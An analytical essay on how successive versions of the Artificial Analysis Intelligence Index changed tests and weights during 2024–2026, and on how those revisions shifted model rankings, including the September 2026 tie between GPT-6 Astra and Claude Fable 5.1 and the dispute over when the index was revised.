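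Artificial Analysis uses its Progress Index for charts of progress over time, the gap between countries and the falling price of a given level of ability. It uses its Intelligence Index for charts of which company or country has the leading model now.

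## The Artificial Analysis index from version 1 to version 5

The current version of the Intelligence Index shows which model leads now. Comparing that model with last spring's leader is harder because Artificial Analysis lists nine versions of the index since January 2026 alone. The table leaves out v4.3.1 and v4.3.2, which changed only how the Elo components are judged and fitted.

| Version and start | Tests added | Tests removed | Category weights | Top score |
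|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1.0–1.3, January 2024 | By December 2024: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, MATH-500, HumanEval | – | None | o1: 90 (December 2024) |
| v2.0, 11 February 2025 | MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam, LiveCodeBench, SciCode, AIME 2024 | MMLU, HumanEval | None | o3 and o4-mini led, no score given |
| v2.1, 5 August 2025 | IFBench, AIME 2025 | MATH-500, AIME 2024 | None | – |
| v2.2, 6 August 2025 | AA-LCR | – | None | – |
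| v3.0, 2 September 2025 | Terminal-Bench Hard, 𝜏²-Bench Telecom | – | None | GPT-5: 68 (autumn); Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2: 73 (December) |
| v4.0, January 2026 | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 | Agents, Coding, General and Scientific Reasoning: 25% each | GPT-5.2: 50 (January); Claude Fable 5: 64.9 (9 June) |
| v4.1, 16 June 2026 | GDPval-AA v2, Terminal-Bench 2.1, 𝜏³-Banking | Their three predecessors, IFBench | Agents 34%, Coding 24%, Scientific Reasoning 24%, General 18% | Claude Fable 5: 60 |
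| v4.1.1, 6 August 2026 | New graders, updated 𝜏³-Banking | – | As in v4.1 | Claude Opus 5: 63 |
| v4.2, 4 September 2026 | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | GPQA Diamond | Agents 30%, General 30%, Coding 20%, Scientific Reasoning 20% | Claude Fable 5.1 led |
| v4.3, September 2026 | AutomationBench-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 𝜏³-Banking, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | As in v4.2 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra: 53 |
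| v5.0, 27 October 2026 | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, CritPt v2 (hard subset), AA-Omniscience v1.1 | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, and the older forms of the last three tests added | Knowledge Work, Coding, Science and General: 25% each | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 |
| v5.0.1, November 2026 | CritPt v2 regraded | – | As in v5.0 | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 |

The early scores are less reliable than the later ones. In December 2024, Artificial Analysis still called its index the Quality Index, and it had estimated o1's score of 90 from results that OpenAI claimed. By the third quarter of 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) was reporting its own results on ten tests, with GPT-5 three points ahead of Grok 4.

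Version numbers are a poor guide to the size of a change. Version 2.1 lasted one day. New or revised tests made up 65% of the weight in v5.0 and half in v4.1, even though v4.1's number suggests a small update to v4.0. None of v4.0's ten tests is in v5.0 in its original form, although v5.0 came only about nine months later.

At three of these transitions, published scores allow a comparison of the same models, or nearly the same ones, before and after.

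### From v3.0 to v4.0: lower scores, same spread

Aigazine reported the last v3.0 scores of the three leading models, and The Decoder reported their first v4.0 scores.

| Model | v3.0 | v4.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 73 | 50 | −23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 73 | 48 | −25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 | 49 | −21 |

Scores fell because much harder tests replaced those on which the best models scored above 90%. Assuming v3.0 weighted its ten tests equally, AIME 2025 and MMLU-Pro together contributed almost 19 of Gemini 3 Pro's 73 points. In v4.0, AA-Omniscience had a weight of 12.5% and contributed only about 4 points to the same model's score.

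AA-Omniscience also helps explain how Claude Opus 4.5 overtook Gemini 3 Pro. According to VentureBeat, Gemini had higher accuracy, 54% to 43%, and a better net score, 13 to 10. But its hallucination rate was 88%, compared with 58% for Opus 4.5, and v4.0 weighted accuracy and non-hallucination (100% minus the hallucination rate) at 6.25% each. Gemini therefore got 4.1 index points from the two measures, and Opus 4.5 got 5.3. The difference of 1.2 points is slightly larger than Opus 4.5's lead on the whole index.

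The harder tests did not spread the three models out. The models were within three points of each other on v3.0 and within two on v4.0. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 also did not widen. It was five points on v3.0 and still about five on v4.0, judging by the 44.6 that MEO Advisors listed for GPT-5 in June. Replacing saturated tests creates room for gaps at the top, but the leaders also have to score differently on the new tests. CritPt, for example, was still too hard to add more than a fraction of a point to any gap.

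This comparison is close to like-for-like, since the models were the same and the effort settings match where the sources name them. Its main weakness is that the differences are small. A two-point lead on v4.0 could be noise, and rounding alone can change a gap by up to a point. Rounding can't explain Opus 4.5's four-point gain on Gemini, but the new order of the three models is still uncertain.

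### From v4.0 to v4.1: the second tier falls away

MEO Advisors listed v4.0 scores on 7 June 2026, and Artificial Analysis (2026) added a v4.0 score for Claude Fable 5 two days later. A week after that, Artificial Analysis launched v4.1 with new scores for many of the same models.

| Model | v4.0 | v4.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 64.9 | 60 | −4.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | −5.4 |
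| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | −5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57.2 | 46 | −11.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 | −10.7 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 | 42 | −11.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 | −7.5 |

The top three models each lost about five points, so the gaps between them barely changed. Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 1.2 points before the change and by about one point after it. But its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview grew from about 4 points to 10. A buyer who checked the index twice that month might have concluded that Google was falling behind, although only the index had changed.

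The increase in the Agents category's weight from 25% to 34% is unlikely to be the main reason that Opus 4.8's lead over Gemini grew by almost six points. Moving 9 percentage points of weight changes the lead by only 9% of the difference between Opus 4.8's lead on the tests that gained weight and its lead on the tests that lost it. To add almost six points this way, its lead would have to be about 64 points larger on the agent tests than on the tests that lost weight, which is hard to believe.

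Replacing tests probably mattered more. Artificial Analysis replaced both tests in the Agents category and Terminal-Bench Hard in the Coding category with new versions, and said two of these better separate frontier models. The three replacements made up half of v4.1. If Opus 4.8's average lead over Gemini was 12 points larger on them than on the old versions, that alone would account for the change.

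The reason Gemini did worse on the new versions is less clear. The new versions allowed longer runs. GDPval-AA raised its limit from 100 turns to 250, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 dropped a cap of one million input tokens per attempt. Gemini spent an average of 1.6 minutes on a v4.1 task, compared with 6.4 for Opus 4.8, so Gemini may have made less use of the extra turns and tokens. However, Artificial Analysis says the old limits on Terminal-Bench mostly stopped models that were already stuck in a loop, which counts against this explanation.

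DeepSeek V4 Pro scored lowest of the seven models on v4.0 but lost less than the three just above it, so the pattern does not simply favour the top of the list. It went from 2.3 points behind MiMo-V2.5-Pro on v4.0 to two points ahead on v4.1.

The two sets of scores cover the same models and are nine days apart, but MEO Advisors did not list effort settings, so some of the v4.0 scores could come from lower settings than the v4.1 scores. This is unlikely for GPT-5.5, because Artificial Analysis also put it about five points behind Claude Fable 5 on v4.0. The v4.0 scores may also not all be fully comparable with each other, because Artificial Analysis changed the grading models for AA-Omniscience and GDPval-AA and re-anchored the GDPval-AA ratings during the five months of v4.0 without changing the version number.

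### From v4.3 to v5.0: wider gaps between models and between settings

Artificial Analysis reported when it launched v5.0 that several gaps had widened since v4.3. The third row below combines its published scores for the two versions.

| Gap | v4.3 | v5.0 | Same models in both versions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, low to max effort | 20 | 29 | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low to max effort | 10 | 20 | Yes |
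| GPT-6 Astra to GLM-5.3 | at most 11 | 25 | Yes |
| Leader to best open-weights model | 3 | 12 | Not stated |

The gaps between effort settings are the cleanest comparison at any of the three transitions, because each compares one model with itself. Components that test multi-step tool use rose from 40% of the weight in v4.3 to 70% in v5.0, and extra reasoning may help more on such tasks than on exam questions. The effort setting can now matter more to buyers than the developer, since Sonnet 5.5's scores at low and max effort are 29 points apart, which is more than the gap between Opus 5.5 and GLM-5.3.

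The gap in the last row depends on which models count as open-weights, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters. The best candidate on v5.0 was Kimi K3.1 Pro with 46, but its developer, Moonshot, had only announced the release of its weights. Among models with released weights, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 led with 32. The gap was 12 points if Kimi K3.1 Pro counts and 26 if it doesn't.

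Artificial Analysis also didn't name the models behind the three-point gap on v4.3. When v4.3 launched in September, the leaders scored 53, and the next four models listed, none of them open, scored between 47 and 51. An open model three points behind the leaders would have been on that list, so the gap probably involves a later open model, most likely Kimi K3.1 Pro. The leader may also have changed after the launch, since Opus 5.5 was not on the September list.

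The third row avoids these problems by following two named models. GLM-5.3 scored at least 42 on v4.3, because it ranked above GLM-5.3 Flash, which scored 42. It then fell to 32 while Astra rose from 53 to 57. The gap between them grew from at most 11 points to 25, so the widening is real even if the figures of 3 and 12 are not strictly comparable.

A more stretched scale explains only part of the change in v5.0. The effort gaps grew by factors of about 1.5 and 2. Stretching a three-point gap by as much would give between 4 and 6 points, so the choice of tests must have had an additional effect specific to open models. Three tests that were not in v4.3 (FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond) accounted for at least 9.5 of the 12 points between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in the earlier comparison. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which was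 in v4.3.

The change from v4.0 to v4.1 in June had a similar effect. Claude Fable 5 led MiniMax M3, one of the two best open-weights models on v4.1, by 10 points on v4.0 and by 16 points on v4.1 a week later. The reported gap between open and closed models therefore depends heavily on the version of the index.

Astra's higher score is also odd because the update was meant to be harder. Part of the reason is that the physics component, which kept its 10% weight, switched from the original CritPt to the hard subset of v2, where models can run code. No model has reached 36% on the original, but Astra scored 72% on the new subset at high effort. If it did about as well at max effort, the switch alone added at least 3.6 points to its index score, nearly the whole rise.

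### The growing share of private tests

Artificial Analysis steadily moved weight to private tests during the same months. When it launched v4.2, it said these tests carried 40% of the weight, "double the figure from v4.1".

| Version | Private share | Private components |
|---|---|---|
| v4.1 | about 20% | AA-Omniscience 12%, CritPt 6% |
| v4.2 | 40% | AA-Omniscience 15%, AA-Briefcase 15%, CritPt 10% |
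| v4.3 | 45% | The same, plus AutomationBench-AA 5% |
| v5.0 | 60% | The same (two in new versions), plus FrontierCode 15% |

The v4.1 components add up to 18%, so "double" is rounded. None of v3.0's ten tests was private. Sometimes "private" means only that the answers are secret, as with the original CritPt, whose problems were public.

Preventing gaming is a good reason for this shift, but the shift doesn't fully prevent it. Companies run their closed models on their own servers, so each test run sends them the tasks, if not the answers. They can also practise on similar material, since Artificial Analysis publishes sample tasks for some of its private tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) mentions research suggesting that Arena rankings partly reflect adaptation to the platform, even though Arena has no answer key to leak.

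The drawback is that outsiders can't check the questions. Stanford HAI also cites a review that found that the share of invalid questions in widely used benchmarks ranged from 2% in MMLU Math to 42% in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reviewers needed to see the questions to find those errors. In v5.0, outsiders can check the questions only for GDP.pdf, HLE-Diamond and the two Terminal-Bench components, which together make up 40% of the weight.

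The remaining tests are private, so readers mostly have to trust the companies that made them. Artificial Analysis made AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, Cognition made FrontierCode, and Zapier made AutomationBench. These four tests make up half of the index. Academic physicists made the other private test, CritPt. Zapier sells workflow automation and Cognition sells coding agents, so they know what such work looks like, but a test built by one company may also reflect the needs of its customers.

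Artificial Analysis has business ties to the companies it ranks. Its 2025 report advertised paid subscriptions, custom benchmarking and "AI Launch Support", which provides performance metrics and independent validation for a company's launch. Artificial Analysis also evaluated Claude Fable 5 for Anthropic before its release. There is no evidence that any of this has affected a score. Outsiders with enough money could check by rerunning the index when all its tests were public, but not all of them are now.

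The open models' poor results on v5.0 seem to have more to do with the kind of task than with whether the tests were private. If developers had tuned these models to public tests, the models should have fallen furthest behind closed ones on the private tests. Instead, the gap was widest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, which are both public. This is weak evidence, because Terminal-Bench-Science was new to the index and developers had had little reason to train for it.

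Good private tests are also hard to replace. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that the industry knows much better how to raise scores than how to create meaningful benchmarks at the frontier. Using companies' tests is one way to address the shortage of good benchmarks. The loss of outside checking would matter less if Artificial Analysis published each private test once it left the index. Reviewers could then measure the error rate of past rankings, and developers would gain nothing by training on the retired questions.

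### Why scores don't carry over between versions

The top scores make little sense as a single series. The best model scored 90 points in December 2024, 73 a year later, 50 in January 2026 and 65 in November 2026. Few readers would conclude that o1 is better than Claude Fable 5.2, but smaller drops are easier to mistake for real declines.

Price statisticians face a similar problem when the basket of goods changes. They solve it by chaining, which means comparing the old and new baskets at a time when they have prices for both. A reader could try the same with models scored on two versions. Willison (2026) noted v4.1.1 scores for GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 in August, and both also have v4.3 scores, as does Claude Opus 5. The last column converts Muse Spark 1.3's v4.3 score of 48 using each of these models as the link.

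| Link | v4.1.1 | v4.3 | Difference | Muse Spark 1.3 on the v4.1.1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | 12 | 60 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (max) | 52 | 38 | 14 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (max) | 53 | 36 | 17 | 65 |

The estimates differ by five points, enough to put Muse Spark 1.3 either three points behind Opus 5, as it was on v4.3, or two points ahead.

A more elaborate conversion formula wouldn't help, because the models changed places. Luna was one point behind DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 on v4.1.1 and two points ahead on v4.3. Any formula that turns a higher old score into a higher new score would put them in the wrong order on v4.3. A conversion needs each model's results on the tests that were removed and the tests that replaced them, which can't be worked out from the total score.

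Gaps between scores can't be converted from one version to another either. Between v4.3 and v5.0, one effort gap grew by 9 points and another by 10, although the first had started twice as large. In June, one of Opus 4.8's leads more than doubled and another stayed the same. A claim such as "the leader has gained 15 points since January" is therefore meaningful only if both scores come from the same version.

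### What rescoring and parallel versions would allow

If an old model has a score on the new version, a reader can separate progress from changes in the index. Let A be the old leader and B the new one:

$$I^{\text{new}}_B - I^{\text{old}}_A = (I^{\text{new}}_B - I^{\text{new}}_A) + (I^{\text{new}}_A - I^{\text{old}}_A)$$

When the index changes version, the change in the top score combines the difference between the old and new leading models with the effect of the revision on the old model's score. Claude Fable 5 led v4.1 with 60 points in June, and Claude Fable 5.1 shared the lead on v4.3 with 53 in September. The top score fell by seven points because the revisions lowered Fable 5's score by ten, to 50, while Fable 5.1 scored three points higher than Fable 5 on v4.3. Without Fable 5's score on v4.3, a reader could not tell whether the leading models had improved.

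Until v5.0, Artificial Analysis rescored much older models. Its 2025 year-end report charted models on v4.0 as far back as o1 and GPT-4. Globaia dropped the index from its public dashboard in November 2026 because v5 "re-scored only the newest models" and could no longer show the race from 2023. The dashboard now uses the Epoch Capabilities Index. o1, which once scored 90, has no v5.0.1 score on the Chinese version of its Artificial Analysis page, *o1 智能、性能与价格分析*. Artificial Analysis now uses its Progress Index for its own charts of progress.

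Cost is one likely reason. According to The Decoder, running v4.0 cost $2,322 for GPT-5.2, $1,574 for Grok 4, $1,510 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $988 for Gemini 3 Pro. At the average of these prices, running it on all 85 models on MEO Advisors' June list would cost about $136,000, though most of them are probably cheaper to run. Companies also withdraw old models, after which outsiders can no longer test them.

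Even with unlimited money, rescoring the oldest models on new tests would reveal little about them. Most of the open-weights models that Artificial Analysis tested on Terminal-Bench-Science scored below 10%. Models from 2023 would presumably score close to zero, which would hide how much better GPT-4 was than GPT-3.5. New models score close to the maximum on old tests, which also hides the differences between them.

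For a month or two after each revision, Artificial Analysis could test every new model on both the old and the new version and publish both scores. Readers would see whether a new model leads on both and have enough pairs of scores to judge how much the revision favours one kind of model. At present the old scores disappear from the website. When v4.1.1 came out, Artificial Analysis switched all its published scores to the new version, so the earlier ones are now found mainly in articles, blogs and copies made by others.

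The extra work would be smaller than it sounds, because tests that made up 40% of v4.3 remain in v5.0. Artificial Analysis still runs GDPval-AA, which made up another 10%, and has tested at least Claude Fable 5.2 on the original CritPt, which also made up 10%. The other 40% came from SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam and the original AA-Omniscience.

School examiners long ago found a way to keep scores comparable when the questions change. The SAT, an American university entrance exam, gets new questions every year, but a harder set doesn't lower students' scores, as datamager points out in describing an AI index built on the same principle. AI models are easier to compare than students in one respect, because the same model can take both the old and the new exam without having learned anything in between. Ho and colleagues link benchmarks in this way. Their method works best for models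 that score neither close to 0% nor close to 100% on the shared tests, so a publisher needs to retest mid-ranking models as well as leaders at every revision.

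## How two models became tied in September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It scored 61 on v4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Four days later, after two revisions to the index, Astra was tied with Fable 5.1 for first place, although neither model had changed.

| Version | Date | Fable 5.1 | Astra | Sol | Fable 5.1's lead over Astra | Astra's lead over Sol |
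|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4.1.1 | 3 September | 66 | 61 | 61 | 5 | 0 |
| v4.2 | 4 September | 57 | 55 | 51 | 2 | 4 |
| v4.3 | 7 September | 53 | 53 | 47 | 0 | 6 |

All scores are for max effort. Artificial Analysis reported that Astra scored four points higher than Sol on v4.2, which puts Sol at 51. The Fable 5.1 scores include a little output from older Claude models, because Anthropic's default settings send safety-flagged requests to them. On v4.1.1, these models produced about 4% of the output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

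Artificial Analysis later rewrote its article on Astra for v4.3, but others had already copied the first-day results. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, quoted the original article on 3 September. That version put Astra level with Sol, five points below Fable 5.1 and also behind Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reproduced the opening paragraph, which said that Astra used fewer tokens than Sol for similar performance, but that its higher prices outweighed the saving.

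The rewritten article, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), reports that Astra matches Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost per task ($3.26 against $7.63). To a buyer, Astra would have looked like an expensive version of Sol on 3 September and a cheap alternative to Fable 5.1 on 9 September.

### From five points to two

If two models' component scores stay the same, a revision changes the gap between them by

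$$\sum_j (w_j^{\text{new}} - w_j^{\text{old}})(s_{Fj} - s_{Aj})$$

where *F* is Fable 5.1, *A* is Astra, and a component has a weight of zero in any version that doesn't include it. The table applies this to v4.2 as far as the published scores allow.

| Component | Weight in v4.1.1 | Weight in v4.2 | Fable 5.1 | Astra | Change in Fable 5.1's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | 20% | 10% | Elo 1853 | Elo about 1666 | −0.9 |
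| GDP.pdf | – | 10% | 26.2 | 33.2 | −0.7 |
| AA-Omniscience non-hallucination | 4% | 5% | 27.4 | 49 | −0.2 |
| AA-Briefcase | – | 15% | Elo 1694 | Elo at most about 1657 | at least +0.3 |
| 𝜏³-Banking | 14% | 5% | ? | ? | ? |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 16% | 10% | 91.4 | ? | ? |
| GPQA Diamond | 6% | – | ? | ? | ? |
| CritPt | 6% | 10% | ? | ? | ? |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12% | 10% | 59.1 | ? | ? |
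| AA-Omniscience accuracy | 8% | 10% | 67.2 | ? | ? |
| SciCode | 8% | 10% | 62.0 | ? | ? |
| AA-LCR | 6% | 5% | ? | ? | ? |

Two of Astra's ratings are estimates. On GDPval-AA, the software company Vellum lists Sol at 1711, from Anthropic's launch table for Fable 5.1, and Artificial Analysis put Astra about 45 points lower, at about 1666. On AA-Briefcase, The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks* reported that Sol ranked below Claude Fable 5 at launch. Fable 5 was rated 1572 and Astra gained about 85 points on Sol, so Astra's rating was at most about 1657. The −0.9 is also based on the assumption that the index converted ratings from both benchmarks in the same way.

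Halving the weight of GDPval-AA, an old test, had the largest effect in the table, and it reduced Fable 5.1's lead by more than adding GDP.pdf did. AA-Briefcase, the biggest addition, helped Fable 5.1.

Astra's weak result on GDPval-AA may be related to how few turns it took. It took 24 turns per task, while Sol took 45 and Fable 5.1 took 60, according to Artificial Analysis. The test is modelled on paid work, so a buyer could reasonably hold the weak result against Astra. GDPval-AA has a weight of 20% in v4.1.1, so the result lowered Astra's score by almost two points relative to Fable 5.1.

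The first four rows explain at most 1.6 of the three points. The rest must come from the other eight rows or from changes in grading. The banking test is the most likely source because it lost nine percentage points of weight. If Fable 5.1 led on it by ten points, the cut would account for 0.9. The announcements don't give either model's banking score, only Fable 5.1's nine-point improvement over Fable 5. Five-point leads for Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and GPQA Diamond would each add another 0.3.

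The totals are rounded too coarsely to recover the missing banking scores, because the true change in the lead could be anywhere from one to five points. Artificial Analysis also corrected AA-LCR's answer keys, regraded SciCode and re-anchored both Elo scales for v4.2, so some component scores changed along with the weights.

### From two points to none

In the second step, v4.3 kept the same weights and replaced only two tests. Terminal-Bench 4.0 replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1, with a weight of 10%, and AutomationBench-AA replaced the banking test, with a weight of 5%.

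Astra's 7.1-point lead over Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 was worth 0.7 index points. Astra scored 68.5% on AutomationBench-AA, but Artificial Analysis's announcement didn't give Fable 5.1's score. If the three scores it gave were the highest, Fable 5.1 scored at most 62.2%, and Astra gained at least 0.3 index points over it. If Fable 5.1 only matched Fable 5's July score of 48.6%, Astra gained 1.0.

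The two new tests therefore favoured Astra by roughly 1.0 to 1.7 points. Fable 5.1 also lost whatever lead it had on the two tests they replaced. A lead of three points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and ten on the banking test would have added a combined 0.8 points, enough to explain the rest of the change.

A smaller change lowered Astra's index score by 0.2 points. Artificial Analysis improved how it passes page images to models on GDP.pdf, and Astra's score on that test fell from 33.2% to 31%. Neither article reports Fable 5.1's score after this change.

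Some of Astra's gain may come from the harness. Artificial Analysis ran Terminal-Bench 2.1 in the Terminus 2 harness and switched to mini-swe-agent for version 4.0, which also has new time and computing limits. The published scores don't show how much of the change came from the harness, the limits or the harder tasks. With only 66 tasks, each run three times, a seven-point difference between two models could easily be noise.

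The tie itself held up well. Artificial Analysis replaced the judges and then changed the statistical fit for the Elo components later that month, and both models still had 53 on v4.3.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*. They were also within a point of each other at every effort setting:

| Effort setting, v4.3.2 | Fable 5.1 | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 53 | 53 |
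| Xhigh | 53 | 52 |
| High | 51 | 51 |
| Medium | 49 | 50 |
| Low | 47 | 46 |

The two models differed more on the company's indices for particular kinds of work. At max effort, Fable 5.1 led by 60 to 57 on strategy and operations and by 58 to 52 on healthcare, so the overall tie would have been of little use to a hospital choosing between them.

### Why Astra pulled away from Sol

Astra's lead over Sol is easier to explain, because Artificial Analysis reported most of the differences between the two. The table converts these differences into index points, and its totals use unrounded figures.

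| Component | Astra's lead over Sol | v4.1.1 | v4.2 | v4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience non-hallucination | 41 points | +1.6 | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| AA-Omniscience accuracy | 4 points | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | about −45 Elo | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| AA-Briefcase | about 85 Elo, later 90 | – | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| GDP.pdf | 5 points, later 4 | – | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 19.2 points | – | – | +1.9 |
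| AutomationBench-AA | about 8.5 points | – | – | +0.4 |
| **Total of these** | | **+1.5** | **+3.4** | **+5.6** |
| **Published lead** | | **0** | **4** | **6** |
| Left for the other tests | | −1.5 | +0.6 | +0.4 |

On v4.3, the listed components account for nearly the whole lead. On v4.1.1, they alone would have put Astra 1.5 points ahead, but the two models had the same score. Astra must therefore have done worse than Sol on some of the remaining tests, even allowing for rounding. The most heavily weighted of these were Terminal-Bench 2.1 and the banking test, which together had 30% of the weight.

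Many readers found it absurd that OpenAI's new flagship, Astra, scored no higher than its predecessor. Saturation may have hidden some of Astra's progress, but it can't make a better model score lower. On v4.1.1, Astra improved greatly in some areas, mainly by hallucinating less, but got worse in others. The revised index shifted weight from the areas where Astra got worse to those where it improved.

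### What other rankings showed that week

The Epoch Capabilities Index ranked Astra first, while Arena had not yet given it an overall rating. Willison noted that Astra also seemed to beat Fable on most of the benchmarks OpenAI reported. The index and OpenAI's reported results overlap, since Epoch AI accepts some results from developers.

Artificial Analysis' other main ranking, the Coding Agent Index, had been more favorable to Astra from the start, but it went through the same change. On the first day, Fable 5.1 led that index with 70 and Astra scored 67, according to OODA Loop. By 9 September both had 62, and Astra's lead over Sol had grown from two points to seven.

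The second tie adds little support for the first, because both indices used Terminal-Bench 4.0. In the coding index, Astra beat Sol on that test by 56% to 37% and on a test of questions about code by 62% to 54%, but lost on a third, DeepSWE, by 68% to 72%. Without Terminal-Bench, Astra would lead Sol by an average of only two points.

Outside evidence suggested that v4.1.1 underrated Astra, but little of it was independent. It also concerned Astra's general standing and gave no reason to think that any particular test in the old index was faulty.

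### The charge that the result came first

Critics online soon accused Artificial Analysis of changing its index because the result looked wrong. They said the company was embarrassed to have Astra tied with Sol when users and other benchmarks ranked the two differently. In their view, it rushed out a revision to bring its ranking into line with theirs. Some of these critics thought the new index was better but still objected to how the company had made the change.

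In its v4.2 announcement, Artificial Analysis said it had been planning v5 for months but wanted an immediate interim update because the leading models were improving so fast. It added that eight months had passed since v4.0 and that it had held back updates to keep the index stable during recent launches. When it announced v4.3 three days after v4.2, the company described the changes as a subset of those planned for v5 and wrote that each one "stands on its own merits". The changes made the tasks more realistic, added private tests and reduced saturation.

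One possible defence is that the revisions lowered everybody's score, Astra's included. This is true but doesn't answer the charge.

| Model | v4.1.1 | v4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | −8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62 | 50 | −12 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |

Scores fell overall because the tests became harder. Fable 5.1 scored 91.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 52.0% on version 4.0. That drop alone took 3.9 points off its total, about as much as it lost between v4.2 and v4.3 of the index. Astra gained ground on the other four models because its total fell by at least four points less than theirs. Those four stayed in the same order, and the gaps between them changed by two points at most.

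The better defence is that the new tests were older than Astra. Artificial Analysis announced AA-Briefcase in June and its version of AutomationBench in July, and it published an AA-Briefcase rating for Fable 5.1 on 1 September, two days before Astra came out. The tests therefore could not have been built in response to a disappointing score for Astra, and Fable 5.1 beat Astra on the largest one.

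The four tests added in September all stayed in v5.0 in October, as Artificial Analysis had said they would. The company halved the weight of GDP.pdf, one of the tests on which Astra beat Fable 5.1, to 5%, but using that weight in September would have made the gap only 0.35 points wider. The full revision helped Astra much more than the interim ones. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model 57 on v5.0.1, while Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives Fable 49 at max effort on v5.0 and 50 at xhigh. Astra had trailed the same model by five points in early September and now led it by about eight. Bringing forward only part of the plan therefore doesn't seem to have favored Astra. However, Artificial Analysis finished v5 after the dispute, so v5 can't prove what the plan was in August.

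The timing is harder to defend. Artificial Analysis said that it had kept the index stable through major launches, but it changed the index the day after one. It could have made the same change a week earlier or a month later, and it could have released different parts of v5 first. A list of planned tests and weights dated before 3 September would remove much of the doubt about these choices, but neither announcement mentions one.

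Most likely, the changes were genuine and already in preparation, and the surprising result affected when they came out. That timing would still bias the ranking toward what people expected, even if every change improved the index. Suppose two models are equally good and the index puts each first half of the time by chance, but everyone expects model A to win. If the publisher revises the index only when model B leads, and each revision amounts to a fresh draw, model A ends up first 75% of the time with one revision allowed and 87.5% with two.

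It is reasonable to investigate an implausible result, because researchers often discover faults in a benchmark that way, and a publisher that ignored such results would leave real errors in place. The bias comes from examining only the results that look wrong. SciCode had been failing correct code that ran too slowly, and that error was just as worth finding when the ranking looked right.

### Who pays the publisher

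Artificial Analysis has commercial ties to companies whose models it ranks, but the documented ties don't explain the September revisions. It disclosed at the top of its article that it had supported Anthropic with a pre-release evaluation of Fable 5.1, and that model then lost its lead. The rewritten article on Astra mentions no similar service for OpenAI.

The company's other connections are less direct. In November 2026, it launched a benchmark with Google DeepMind, whose models are also in the index. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor, has a stake in Artificial Analysis, according to a disclosure in *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. Neither fact is evidence of bias towards OpenAI or Anthropic.

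A company like this also depends on its reputation. Readers stop consulting an index that contradicts their own experience, and developers stop quoting it. The publisher therefore has a reason to prefer results that look plausible, whoever they favour. This motive fits the September case better than a payment from either company would. Disclosing customers and investors doesn't remove this pressure, so rules on how the index may change have to address it.

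### Revision dates fixed in advance

One proposal from the discussion was that Artificial Analysis should commit to a regular update schedule, so that revisions would happen whether or not the latest ranking looked odd. The company made no revisions between January and June but four in September, including the two small ones after v4.3.

A fixed calendar for version changes would not be enough by itself. Fable 5.1 and Astra came out within days of each other, and at that pace almost any date falls close to a major launch. The publisher could also choose the new tests and weights in the last week, after seeing the results. It would need to publish the tests, weights and grading rules some time before they took effect. If Artificial Analysis had published the v4.3 weights on 1 August for use from 1 October, readers would have had no reason to suspect that Astra's score had influenced them.

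Such a rule has drawbacks. Readers would have spent most of September with an index that still included the saturated GPQA Diamond and showed no progress from Sol to Astra. Developers would have had two months to prepare for the new tests, which is a bigger concern for public tests such as Terminal-Bench 4.0 than for private ones. They might also time a release for just before or after a revision, depending on which version suited their model.

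It makes no sense to keep a known error until the next scheduled date, so Artificial Analysis could correct errors separately, at once, and report how much each model's score changed. The August update came close, because it repaired the grading and the banking test without changing any weights. But v4.2 combined the SciCode repair with two new tests and a full set of new weights, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to the score changes.

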